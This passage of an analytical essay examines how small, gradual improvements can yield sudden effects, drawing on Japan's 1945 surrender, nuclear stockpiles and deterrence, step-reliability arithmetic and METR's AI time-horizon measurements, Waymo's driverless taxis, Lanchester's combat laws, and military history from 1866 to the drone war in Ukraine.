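Wilson and the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa think the Soviet attack mattered more. Wilson argues that Japan hoped to get better terms either by fighting a last battle or through peace talks arranged by the Soviet Union, which was still neutral. Both hopes survived Hiroshima, but the Soviets could not mediate in a war they had joined, and Japan could not fight a decisive battle on two fronts. Frank replies that the Japanese army had already given up on holding Manchuria and that the Soviets had few landing craft.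 But the invasion ended any hope of mediation, however well Japanese troops might have fought.

Wilson also cites the timing of the Supreme Council's meetings, which is weaker evidence than it looks. The council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima, but it met within about six hours of hearing about the invasion. According to Hasegawa's *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (2007), Suzuki's staff were already arranging a meeting for 9 August when the news arrived, and had failed to get an earlier date because some military members were busy. Hasegawa replies that the meeting on the 9th needed a fresh summons. Either way, it is hard to believe that men who thought the war was lost because of Hiroshima would have let other appointments delay them.

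Hasegawa's best evidence is a telegram that Togo sent to Moscow on 7 August, after the cabinet had discussed the atomic bomb. Togo told his ambassador to get the Soviet reply about mediation at once, so he was still following the old policy. On 13 August Suzuki warned that if Japan waited, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, as well as Manchuria and Korea. He wanted to surrender while Japan could still deal with the United States.

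Historians can date most of these decisions from the surviving records, but the records are much less reliable about motives. Japanese officials burned many of their papers before the occupation began. American codebreakers had kept copies of diplomatic telegrams, which are authentic because the senders did not know anyone else was reading them. The telegrams show what Tokyo asked its ambassadors to do, but not what the emperor privately thought. For his thoughts, historians depend largely on diaries and on interviews with men who had reasons to protect the emperor or themselves.

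Even the emperor's public explanations differ. On 17 August he issued a separate message to the armed forces, which gave the Soviet attack as a reason for surrender and did not mention the bomb. Air raids had hurt civilians but had not made soldiers surrender, so he may have given each audience the reason it would find easiest to accept. The navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, told his deputy on 12 August that the bombs and the Soviet attack were both gifts from heaven. They let the government stop fighting without admitting his greatest worry, unrest at home.

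Hasegawa concludes that Soviet entry alone would almost certainly have ended the war before November, but that the two bombs alone would probably not have. Asada finds this kind of reasoning unconvincing, and the claim about the bombs is especially hard to judge because more were on the way. The evidence on timing suggests it was the Soviet attack that made the government face the Allied terms. The bomb probably made the emperor and Suzuki keener to end the war, and may have made surrender easier to excuse. The war ended abruptly, but the bomb was only one cause, and Japan already faced famine under a naval blockade.

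### Too few bombs

After the war only the United States had atomic bombs, but it had very few. The Department of Energy (1993) published the official numbers, and the last column below multiplies them by the Survey's figures of 1,200 to 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs for each atomic bomb.

| Year | US atomic bombs | Equivalent in ordinary bombs, tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2,400–4,200 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11,000–19,000 |
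| 1947 | 13 | 16,000–27,000 |
| 1948 | 50 | 60,000–105,000 |
| 1949 | 170 | 204,000–357,000 |
| 1950 | 299 | 359,000–628,000 |

American aircraft had dropped about 160,000 tons on Japan's home islands, and the Allies had dropped about 2.7 million tons on Europe. By this estimate, the whole American stockpile of 1947 could have done at most about a sixth of the damage that Japan had suffered. The figures for 1949 and 1950 are somewhat low because the newer bombs were more powerful. An atomic campaign would also have done its damage in days or weeks, leaving the enemy less time to repair factories or move people out of cities.

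Even these bombs were not ready to use. A trained team needed about two days to assemble one, and most of the wartime teams had gone home. When Truman learned the state of the stockpile in 1947, the armed forces had no teams to assemble the few bombs they had, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Military planners thought defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs.

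Atomic bombs also needed suitable aircraft, and few were available. A B-29 needed structural changes to carry one, and of the 46 B-29s that had these changes at the end of the war, only 23 were still in service at the end of 1946. Jacob Battle counts 22 available bombers in 1947, and notes that Strategic Air Command, the force that would fly them, had no access to the weapons, which a civilian agency held.

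In June 1948, despite the American monopoly on atomic bombs, the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin, where two million people lived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* reports that Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but that they were not equipped for atomic bombs. American and British aircraft then carried in more than two million tons of supplies, mostly coal and food, until the Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949. The monopoly may have helped deter Stalin from shooting down the transports or attacking Western Europe, but nobody has shown that he intended to do either.

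The crisis did change American policy. The magazine lists it among the events that led the United States to build a long-range atomic force. The American stockpile grew almost fourfold in 1948 and more than threefold in 1949, so its rapid growth began three years after Hiroshima.

### How deterrence became mutual

For a country to deter a nuclear attack, enough of its weapons have to survive one. In simple terms:

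weapons that land in reply = weapons owned × share that survive the first strike × share that get through

Suppose a country keeps 200 bombs at a few known airfields. If a surprise attack leaves it with 5 per cent of them, and half of the remaining bombers reach their targets, it can land five bombs in reply. If it instead keeps 200 warheads of the same explosive power on submarines at sea, and 70 per cent survive and 90 per cent of those reach their targets, it can land 126. Only in the second case could the attacker be sure of losing most of its large cities.

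The Soviet Union was far from this position in the early 1950s. It tested its first bomb in August 1949 and had about 150 by 1954, according to CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, but few Soviet aircraft could reach the United States and return. It had about 1,600 weapons by 1960 and about 3,300 by 1962, but most still could not reach North America.

Thermonuclear bombs, which get much of their energy from joining light atoms, made each bomber that got through far more destructive. The United States tested the first large thermonuclear bomb in 1952, and in 1954 it exploded one about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By the two-thirds rule, a bomb that powerful would flatten about a hundred times the area. A defence that stopped nine bombers in ten might have saved a country from atomic bombs, but it would have been little help against thermonuclear ones.

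Missiles then removed most of the remaining chance of defence. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 could reach the United States in about half an hour, and nothing could shoot it down. But it took many hours to prepare for launch and stood in the open, so a surprise attack could easily destroy it. Missiles in buried silos and submarines solved this problem during the 1960s. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 (Norris, 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*).

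Mutual deterrence has no agreed starting date. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, puts it in the late 1950s, while Norris writes that only the United States had mature nuclear forces during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. A country may also hesitate to attack long before it is certain it would be destroyed, since losing even five cities would be a catastrophe. By either date, the military balance took more than a decade to change as sharply as explosive power had, and that change required two further inventions and thousands more weapons.

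### What people expected

One could object that governments plan for the wars they might have to fight, so the bomb may have changed strategy as soon as people knew it worked, however few bombs there were.

Hiroshima quickly changed Soviet priorities. The Soviet Union had run a small atomic programme since 1943, relying partly on information from spies. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government put a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of building a bomb. The committee had priority for scientists, prisoners' labour and scarce materials, even though the war had left millions homeless. American air planners also reacted quickly. In September they asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, when the United States had enough material for one or two.

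The American government was slower to act on such expectations. It let its bomber force shrink to half strength and made only 11 more bombs in the next two years. Its armed services also disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the air force expected a Soviet bomb by 1952, the army in 1960 and the navy in 1965.

Expectations about the bomb jumped in August 1945, most clearly in Moscow, and within weeks they changed what governments researched and built. They had less effect on what Stalin was willing to risk. He blockaded Berlin fourteen months before he had his own bomb.

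## Why can a small gain in reliability make a system suddenly useful?

The Nagasaki bomb had to set off 32 explosive charges within about a millionth of a second of one another, so that they squeezed its plutonium core evenly. Suppose each charge fired on time in 95 per cent of attempts, and one late charge was enough to spoil the explosion. The bomb would then have worked only 19 per cent of the time. With charges that were 99.9 per cent reliable, it would have worked 97 per cent of the time.

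Many machines and jobs consist of a long series of steps that must all go right. If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others, then

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

For a task of 100 steps, this gives about 0.003 per cent when p is 0.9, 37 per cent when p is 0.99 and 90 per cent when p is 0.999. The same formula gives the length of task that a system completes half the time:

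n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 50 per cent chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing about 693. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles this length, so going from 99 to 99.5 per cent doubles it, and the smaller gain from 99.5 to 99.75 per cent doubles it again. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) argues that short tests make AI progress look slower than it is, because scores flatten as they approach 100 per cent while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing.

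### How sudden is the change?

Raising the success rate on a 100-step task from 10 to 90 per cent requires the error rate per step to fall from about 2.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent, or roughly 22-fold. If errors halve every year, this takes between four and five years. The table starts with an error rate of 8 per cent and also shows a shorter and a longer task.

| Year | Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Average of the three |
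|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 4% | 66% | 2% | 0% | 23% |
| 2 | 2% | 82% | 13% | 0% | 32% |
| 3 | 1% | 90% | 37% | 0% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 1% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% | 61% |
| 6 | 0.125% | 99% | 88% | 29% | 72% |
| 7 | 0.0625% | 99% | 94% | 54% | 82% |

Success on the 100-step task rises from 13 to 78 per cent in three years, but the average rises by 8 to 11 points a year. A business that needs one particular task may therefore experience a sudden change while the change across the economy is gradual, much as adoption is slower when users' thresholds vary widely.

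The reliability a user needs depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a completed task is worth $100 and an unnoticed failure costs $900. Using the system is profitable only if it succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, which for the 100-step task happens in year 7. Now suppose someone can check each result for $10, catch every failure and throw the bad work away at no further cost. The system is then profitable above 10 per cent success, which it reaches in year 2, so cheap checking can bring a technology into use five years sooner without any change in the technology.

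### One weak part

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch because a rubber seal, or O-ring, failed in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after it in 1993. Leaving out capital, his model is

output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output if everyone works perfectly, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's task. A worker with a q of 0.5 halves the value of everybody else's work. Kremer concluded that firms do best by putting highly skilled workers together, and that small differences in skill can produce large differences in output and wages.

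The model also implies that improving one part is worth more when the other parts are good. If one part of a ten-part product has a q of 0.5 and engineers raise it to 0.99, output rises from 7 to 13 per cent of the maximum when the other nine parts are at 0.8, and from 46 to 90 per cent when they are at 0.99.

The multiplication applies only where one failure ruins the rest, or where nobody can easily find and fix it. A restaurant with bad coffee can still sell dinners, and a programmer can often use a draft with a few mistakes.

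### How long a task can AI finish?

METR tries to measure AI models' reliability over long tasks by publishing their time horizons. It mostly pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

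The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the required success rate. A METR report of May 2026, cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success (uncertainty range 5 to 61 hours) but only 1.5 hours for 80 per cent (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). METR thought that companies' unreleased models had probably reached at least 16 hours at 50 per cent and 3 to 4 hours at 80 per cent. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

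These horizons can grow quickly from one model to the next. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a rise from about 5 to about 12 hours between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but had expected horizons of only about 24 hours by the end of the year.

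The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. The 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. Horizons were then doubling every seven months. At that pace, the success rate on a task would rise from 10 to 90 per cent in about two years and seven months, and from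 50 to 99 per cent in about four years.

The later figures do not fit a constant rate well. A 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours implies an 80 per cent horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR's estimate was 1.5. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data added one more number, k, to the formula:

chance of success = 0.5^((task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

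A k of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower k means failures become less frequent as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent has a 1.8-hour horizon at 80 per cent, which is close to METR's figure. Its horizon at 99 per cent is less than a minute, compared with about ten minutes under a constant failure rate. Ord regards the 99 per cent horizons as "deeply uncertain", because this curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well but differ twentyfold at that level. METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

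Human time is also an imperfect substitute for the number of steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some apparent jumps in time horizon may occur because difficulty barely rises over this range. The growth rate across many models is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, while plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

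METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark figures are estimates, but even a much smaller gap would mean that a firm cannot use METR's chart to find its own threshold.

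### When the steps are not independent

The pⁿ formula assumes that p stays the same and that no step affects another, but checking the steps raises p. If each step fails 1 per cent of the time, and a checker catches nine errors in ten and has the step redone, the error rate falls to about 0.1 per cent. Success on 100 steps then rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Repeating the whole task also helps, if someone can recognise a good result. Five independent attempts, each with a 37 per cent chance of success, give a 90 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

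Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, though. METR repeatedly ran GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always solved about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could help with the mixed tasks but would probably do little for those it always failed. Users have to wait for a better model or change the task in those cases.

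This mixture of easy and hard tasks also complicates Ord's revised view. Suppose an agent fails at 10 per cent of steps on half its tasks and at 0.1 per cent of steps on the other half. Its average failure rate on the first step is about 5 per cent. After 50 steps it has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so the failure rate on the remaining tasks is about 0.15 per cent per step, even though no task has become easier. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we cannot tell from curves like METR's whether the failure rate really falls during a task or only appears to fall because of this sorting. The curves are even compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task. So a k below 1 is not good evidence that agents recover from their mistakes.

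Experiments that score every step give more direct evidence, and they mostly show that individual steps become harder in long tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each with a number. In every round the models looked up some of the words and added their numbers to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per step fell as the rounds went on. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier rounds, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

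Reasoning models can still become less accurate at each step when a task is longer. Zhao gave two of them the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on these early steps. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to read. A developer who measures p on short tasks and raises it to the power n may therefore overestimate the system's reliability on long ones, unless the system can also check its work.

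### Are the jumps only in the scoring?

AI researchers had argued about a similar question before time horizons existed. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. On tests such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the earlier scores, so people worried that dangerous abilities might also appear without warning.

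Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring had created many of these jumps. More than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under one of two measures. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the right option first. When the researchers counted the wrong symbols in arithmetic answers from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, performance improved smoothly with model size.

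A sum with a five-digit answer is correct only if all five digits are. If a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50 to 70, 90 and then 98 per cent, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 17, 59 and then 90 per cent. Someone who tracked accuracy per digit would see steady progress and could predict the jump.

But users often judge results as all-or-nothing too. A company can't send out an invoice with one of its five digits wrong, and Wei replied to the criticism by saying that people want the exact answer in arithmetic. A smooth measure better predicts when an ability will arrive, though an all-or-nothing measure may be closer to its impact. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found in 2024 that some jumps remain even with smooth measures. On certain tests, models stayed at the level of guessing until their general error in predicting text fell below a threshold.

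### Driverless taxis

A taxi company that tests self-driving cars has to pay a safety driver on every trip, because nobody knows in advance which trips will need one. Better software doesn't reduce what the company spends on wages until it can remove the driver, which saves the driver's entire wage.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, approached this point gradually. Safety drivers took over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015 and about once every 30,000 miles in 2020, according to its reports to California's motor vehicle regulator. The measure is crude because companies chose where to drive and had some freedom over which takeovers to report. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona.

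Passengers would hardly have noticed most of this progress. On five-mile trips, one takeover per 1,200 miles means a driver has to take over on one trip in 240, and one per 30,000 miles means one trip in 6,000. For a fleet making 51,000 trips a day, though, that improvement cuts takeovers from about 210 a day to about nine. Many of those nine would not have led to a crash, and Waymo also has remote staff who can advise a car that has stopped and can't proceed. Because one person can help many cars this way, the software can be less reliable than it would otherwise need to be, although remote advice does not help when a child runs into the road.

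A single failure can also put a company back below the threshold. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Cruise's cars had handled most ordinary driving well enough, but their software was poor at determining what to do after that kind of collision.

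Waymo's traffic grew much more gradually than its wage costs per car fell, because the company needed vehicles, depots and permission in each new city. By September 2026 it was making about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial service at the start of that month. Expansion has become faster. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that October's additions all came within a week.

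Waymo has no driver to pay, but Hubbard finds that nearly half of the miles its cars drive carry no passenger, so the company pays for almost two miles of driving for each mile it can sell. Even so, it may already be taking business from other drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites data from the analytics company Gridwise showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. A fall in demand or a larger number of drivers could also have caused this.

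## How have gradual improvements in weapons produced sudden results in battle?

An army that is only slightly worse than its enemy can lose a whole country in a few weeks, while drivers who lose some fares to Waymo can keep working. One reason for such sudden defeats is that armies may own a new weapon for years before one of them works out how to fight with it. Another is that losses in battle lead to further losses, because fewer soldiers are left to fire back.

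### Learning to use a weapon

European armies had cannon in significant numbers by about the 1320s, but for another century besieged towns mostly held out until their supplies ran low. In the 1420s many more began surrendering because gunfire had wrecked their walls. Gunmakers had lengthened the barrels, iron had become cheaper and gunpowder stronger, and armies had organised siege trains to move and fire the guns.

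In *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994), the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich argues that a military revolution needs new technology, weapons systems built from it, new ways of operating and organisations that can carry them out. By his count there have been as many as ten since the fourteenth century. Muskets are an example of what a new way of operating can add. By the 1550s they could pierce plate armour at a hundred metres, but they were slow to reload. In the 1590s the Dutch drew up their musketeers in long lines, and each line fired, then withdrew to reload while the next one fired. With six lines and a minute to reload, they could fire a volley every ten seconds without any improvement in the musket.

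Krepinevich compares such changes to water, which cools steadily but freezes at one temperature. The change may take decades, as the move from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships did, but in his view the recognition that the old ways of fighting no longer work comes suddenly.

This theory is hard to test because after any victory a historian can find something the winner organised better. The best evidence comes from wars in which both sides had similar weapons.

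### The arithmetic of losses

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of a battle in which everyone can see and shoot at everyone else. Suppose there are R red soldiers and B blue ones. Each red soldier puts r blue soldiers out of action per hour, and each blue soldier puts b red ones out of action. Then

dB/dt = −r × R and dR/dt = −b × B

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

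dR/dB = (b × B) ÷ (r × R), so r × R dR = b × B dB

Integrating both sides gives Lanchester's square law:

r × R² − b × B² = constant

Suppose each side starts with 1,000 soldiers and red is 20 per cent more effective, so r is 1.2 and b is 1. The constant is 1.2 × 1,000² − 1,000² = 200,000. When blue has nobody left, 1.2 × R² must still equal 200,000, so red has about 408 survivors.

| Red's advantage in effectiveness | Red survivors when blue has none |
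|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 5% | 218 |
| 20% | 408 |
| 100% | 707 |

Results change fastest when the two sides are nearly equal. If red starts 5 per cent behind and gains one percentage point a year, within ten years it goes from losing all its soldiers to winning with a fifth of them left. Most of its later gains add much less.

Under the law, an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so an army half the size of its enemy needs soldiers four times as effective to match it. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows how much the outcome also depends on how the armies meet. Suppose a green army of 1,000 fights a red army of 2,000, and each green soldier is three times as effective as a red one. If they all fight at once, red wins with 1,000 soldiers left. With the same weapons, green wins with about 577 left if it can fight one half of the red army and then the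 other.

The square law assumes aimed fire. If both sides fire blindly into an area, a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit, so its strength grows only in proportion to its numbers. In the first example, red would finish with 167 survivors instead of 408.

### How badly the law fits

The square law's best match is with the battle for Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American marines captured in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which the law had an R² of 0.99, so it accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the data. But two rival laws had values of 0.90 and 0.94, and the daily records cover only the American side.

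The law fits larger land battles poorly. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used daily figures from two Second World War battles and found that none of the basic laws fitted well or consistently outperformed the others. According to Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, R² for Kursk was around 0.1 under all three laws. Another team raised it to about 0.8 by splitting Kursk into phases such as attack and withdrawal. However, assuming average losses within each phase worked equally well, so including the sizes of the armies did not improve the fit.

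Pincombe and colleagues also found that from the fourth day at Kursk, the amount of rifle and machine-gun ammunition the Germans fired did not depend on how many German soldiers were fighting. This undermines the model's basic assumption that more soldiers fire more shots. MacKay expects the model to fit poorly because a large battle is usually a string of small engagements. Armies also tend to retreat or surrender long before they have lost everyone.

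The square law is therefore unsuitable for predicting battles. It still helps explain how a small advantage can grow during the fighting, and why a commander would want to engage one part of the enemy's force at a time.

### France in 1940

Tanks had been in use for 24 years when Germany attacked France in 1940. At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly 500 British tanks broke the German line along a twelve-kilometre front within hours, but the British had no plan to exploit such a fast breakthrough. Tanks and aircraft then improved gradually on all sides. Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

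| May 1940 | Germany | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 141 | 135 |
| Artillery guns | 7,378 | 13,974 |
| Tanks on the north-eastern front | 2,439 | 3,254 (French only) |
| Fighter aircraft | about 1,250 | fewer than 800 (modern French types only) |

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, experts rated the best French tanks, the Somua S35 and the Char B1, above typical German tanks. More than half of the German tanks were light models armed only with machine guns or a small cannon.

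French tanks had thicker armour and better guns than German tanks, but armour and guns are only part of a tank's quality. In the S35 and the B1, the commander sat alone in the turret and had to load and fire its gun while directing the crew. German tanks also had radios, on the orders of the tank general Heinz Guderian. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* considers this a decisive advantage in fast-moving battles because the French had too few radios. Krepinevich writes that both sides had modern radios. Both statements can be true, since the French could have had modern radios without fitting them to every tank.

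Germany had an advantage in the air, but HistoryNet, the source of the fighter figures, suggests that the French shortage of aircraft mattered less than some histories claim. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Germany's new form of war* that the advantage was slight, and that Germany had it only because it took the enormous risk of committing its whole air force to the first assault.

The Germans concentrated their tanks in the same way. They put all of them into ten armoured divisions, each with its own infantry, artillery and engineers, and sent seven through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in southern Belgium and Luxembourg. The French spread many of their tanks along the front in small units to support infantry. On 13 May German troops crossed the river Meuse at Sedan, after hours of bombing had shaken the French reservists on the other side. A week later German tanks reached the English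 Channel, more than 200 kilometres away, and cut off the best Allied forces.

Those forces were in Belgium because the French expected the main attack there. France had even sent an army from its reserve towards the Netherlands. MacKay recounts that when Winston Churchill visited French headquarters and asked where the strategic reserve was, he was told there was none. The Germans could therefore defeat the Allies one part at a time, as the green soldiers did in MacKay's example.

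The French had good reason to expect the main attack in Belgium, since the first three German plans, drafted between October 1939 and January 1940, put it there. Hitler changed the plan after a German officer carrying part of it crash-landed in Belgium, though some of his generals had already been arguing for the Ardennes. The new plan could easily have failed. German columns jammed the forest roads for days, and Allied bombers did little to stop them.

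According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser thinks that Blitzkrieg (lightning war) was largely improvised. The German High Command tried several times to slow its own tanks, and won partly because it temporarily lost control of them. The Germans had spent years preparing their radios and armoured divisions, so luck doesn't explain those. But if the same army had followed its plan of October 1939, it would have met the strongest Allied forces head-on, and the war in the west might have lasted much longer. Better organisation made a quick victory possible, but how quick it was probably depended on how the French deployed and on German luck.

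### Prussia in 1866

Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866 with the needle gun, a rifle it had adopted 25 years earlier. The gun loaded at the rear, so a Prussian soldier could reload several times as fast as an Austrian, and could do it lying down. At Náchod, one of the first battles, Austria lost about 5,700 men and Prussia about 1,100.

Railways had also spread gradually since the 1830s. That April, Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, wrote in his *Memorandum on the Possible War between Prussia and Austria* that five railway lines could bring his army to the frontier in 25 days, while Austria had only one line. A movement on that scale required a trained staff to plan it, as well as the track.

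Moltke's armies advanced separately and came together at Königgrätz on 3 July. Each side had over 200,000 men in all, but by noon only two of the three Prussian armies had arrived, and Austria's longer-ranged artillery was holding them off. The telegraph line to the third army had failed, so two officers had ridden through the night with its orders. That army reached the Austrian flank with nearly 100,000 men at about 2.30 p.m., and Austria was in retreat that afternoon. Austria lost at least 31,000 men and Prussia about 9,000.

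Prussia soon lost its lead in rifles. Weapons and Warfare reports that every army in Europe rushed to buy rear-loading rifles within days. By 1870 France had one with three times the range of the needle gun, but Prussia and its German allies still won the war. That suggests the Prussian staff mattered more than the rifle, although Prussia also had better artillery by then. Prussia's organisation took longer to copy. *The Prusso-German RMA, 1840–1871* reports that every other European great power except Britain had adopted Prussia's main technologies and methods within 25 years.

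### Methods and money

The political scientist Stephen Biddle gives equipment even less weight than Krepinevich does. In *Military Power* (2004) he argues that since about 1917 results in battle have depended mainly on how well an army uses what it has, which he calls force employment. Skilled attackers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while others fire at the enemy. Skilled defenders hide, prepare positions many kilometres deep and keep reserves. In his view, new weapons do most of their damage to armies that can't do these things.

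In March 1918, the Germans broke through shallow British defences with much the same weapons that had failed for three years. In July 1944, near Caen in Normandy, the British attacked with about a thousand tanks and control of the air, but deep German defences stopped them after about eleven kilometres. The two battles suit Biddle's argument well, and he chose them partly because a forecast based on weapons and numbers would have been wrong. They show that how an army fights can matter more than its equipment, but not how often this happens.

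In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a military's ability to adopt a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much it strains the organisation. Aircraft carriers were expensive and also required navies to retrain and to promote a different kind of officer, so few countries used them well. An innovation that costs little but requires a lot of reorganisation may favour newcomers, because successful older forces have more habits and careers to protect. In the threshold model, an army therefore has two adoption thresholds, one financial and one organisational.

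### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones are cheap enough for both sides in Ukraine to use in huge numbers. Many are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera and crashes into a soldier or vehicle. A typical one costs a few hundred dollars.

Latvia's intelligence service estimated in January 2026 that drones caused 70 to 80 per cent of the deaths and injuries on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers ‘record’ soldier casualties as Ukraine ups drone production* (2026) reports that Ukraine counted 35,351 Russian casualties in March and attributed 96 per cent of them to drones. Ukraine's defence minister said there was video of every strike. A count based on video probably overstates the drones' share, because drones film their own attacks and artillery shells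 do not.

Even if we knew drones' exact share of casualties, we would not know how many casualties they have added. Both armies have at times been short of artillery shells and have partly replaced them with drones. Some of the soldiers killed by drones might otherwise have died from shellfire, much as many patients cured by penicillin could have recovered with the older drug.

Drones have not produced a victory like Germany's in 1940. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* reports that Russian forces took 21 months to advance 39 kilometres to the city of Pokrovsk, or about 60 metres a day, and committed at least 170,000 troops. The Latvian service thinks drones make a breakthrough less likely. Soldiers and vehicles that gather for an attack are easy to see from the air, so it is hard to concentrate a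 force as the Germans did at Sedan.

Both sides also copy each other quickly. When jammers began cutting the radio link between pilots and drones, Russia introduced drones in 2024 that trail a thin optical cable, which jammers cannot affect. Ukraine had its own in service within about a year. Troops have also hung nets over supply roads and used small interceptor drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, Russia stepped up its attacks behind the front in January 2026 after fitting many drones with Starlink satellite terminals, which extended their range. Nobody seems to have measured how long a typical advantage lasts, but these examples suggest months rather than years, which is still longer than the six weeks France had to adapt in 1940.

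When both sides improve equally, Lanchester's equations give the same winner. If red and blue both become twice as effective in the earlier example, red still has 408 survivors, but the battle takes half the time. In practice, drones probably help defenders more than attackers, which would explain why losses have risen with so little movement.

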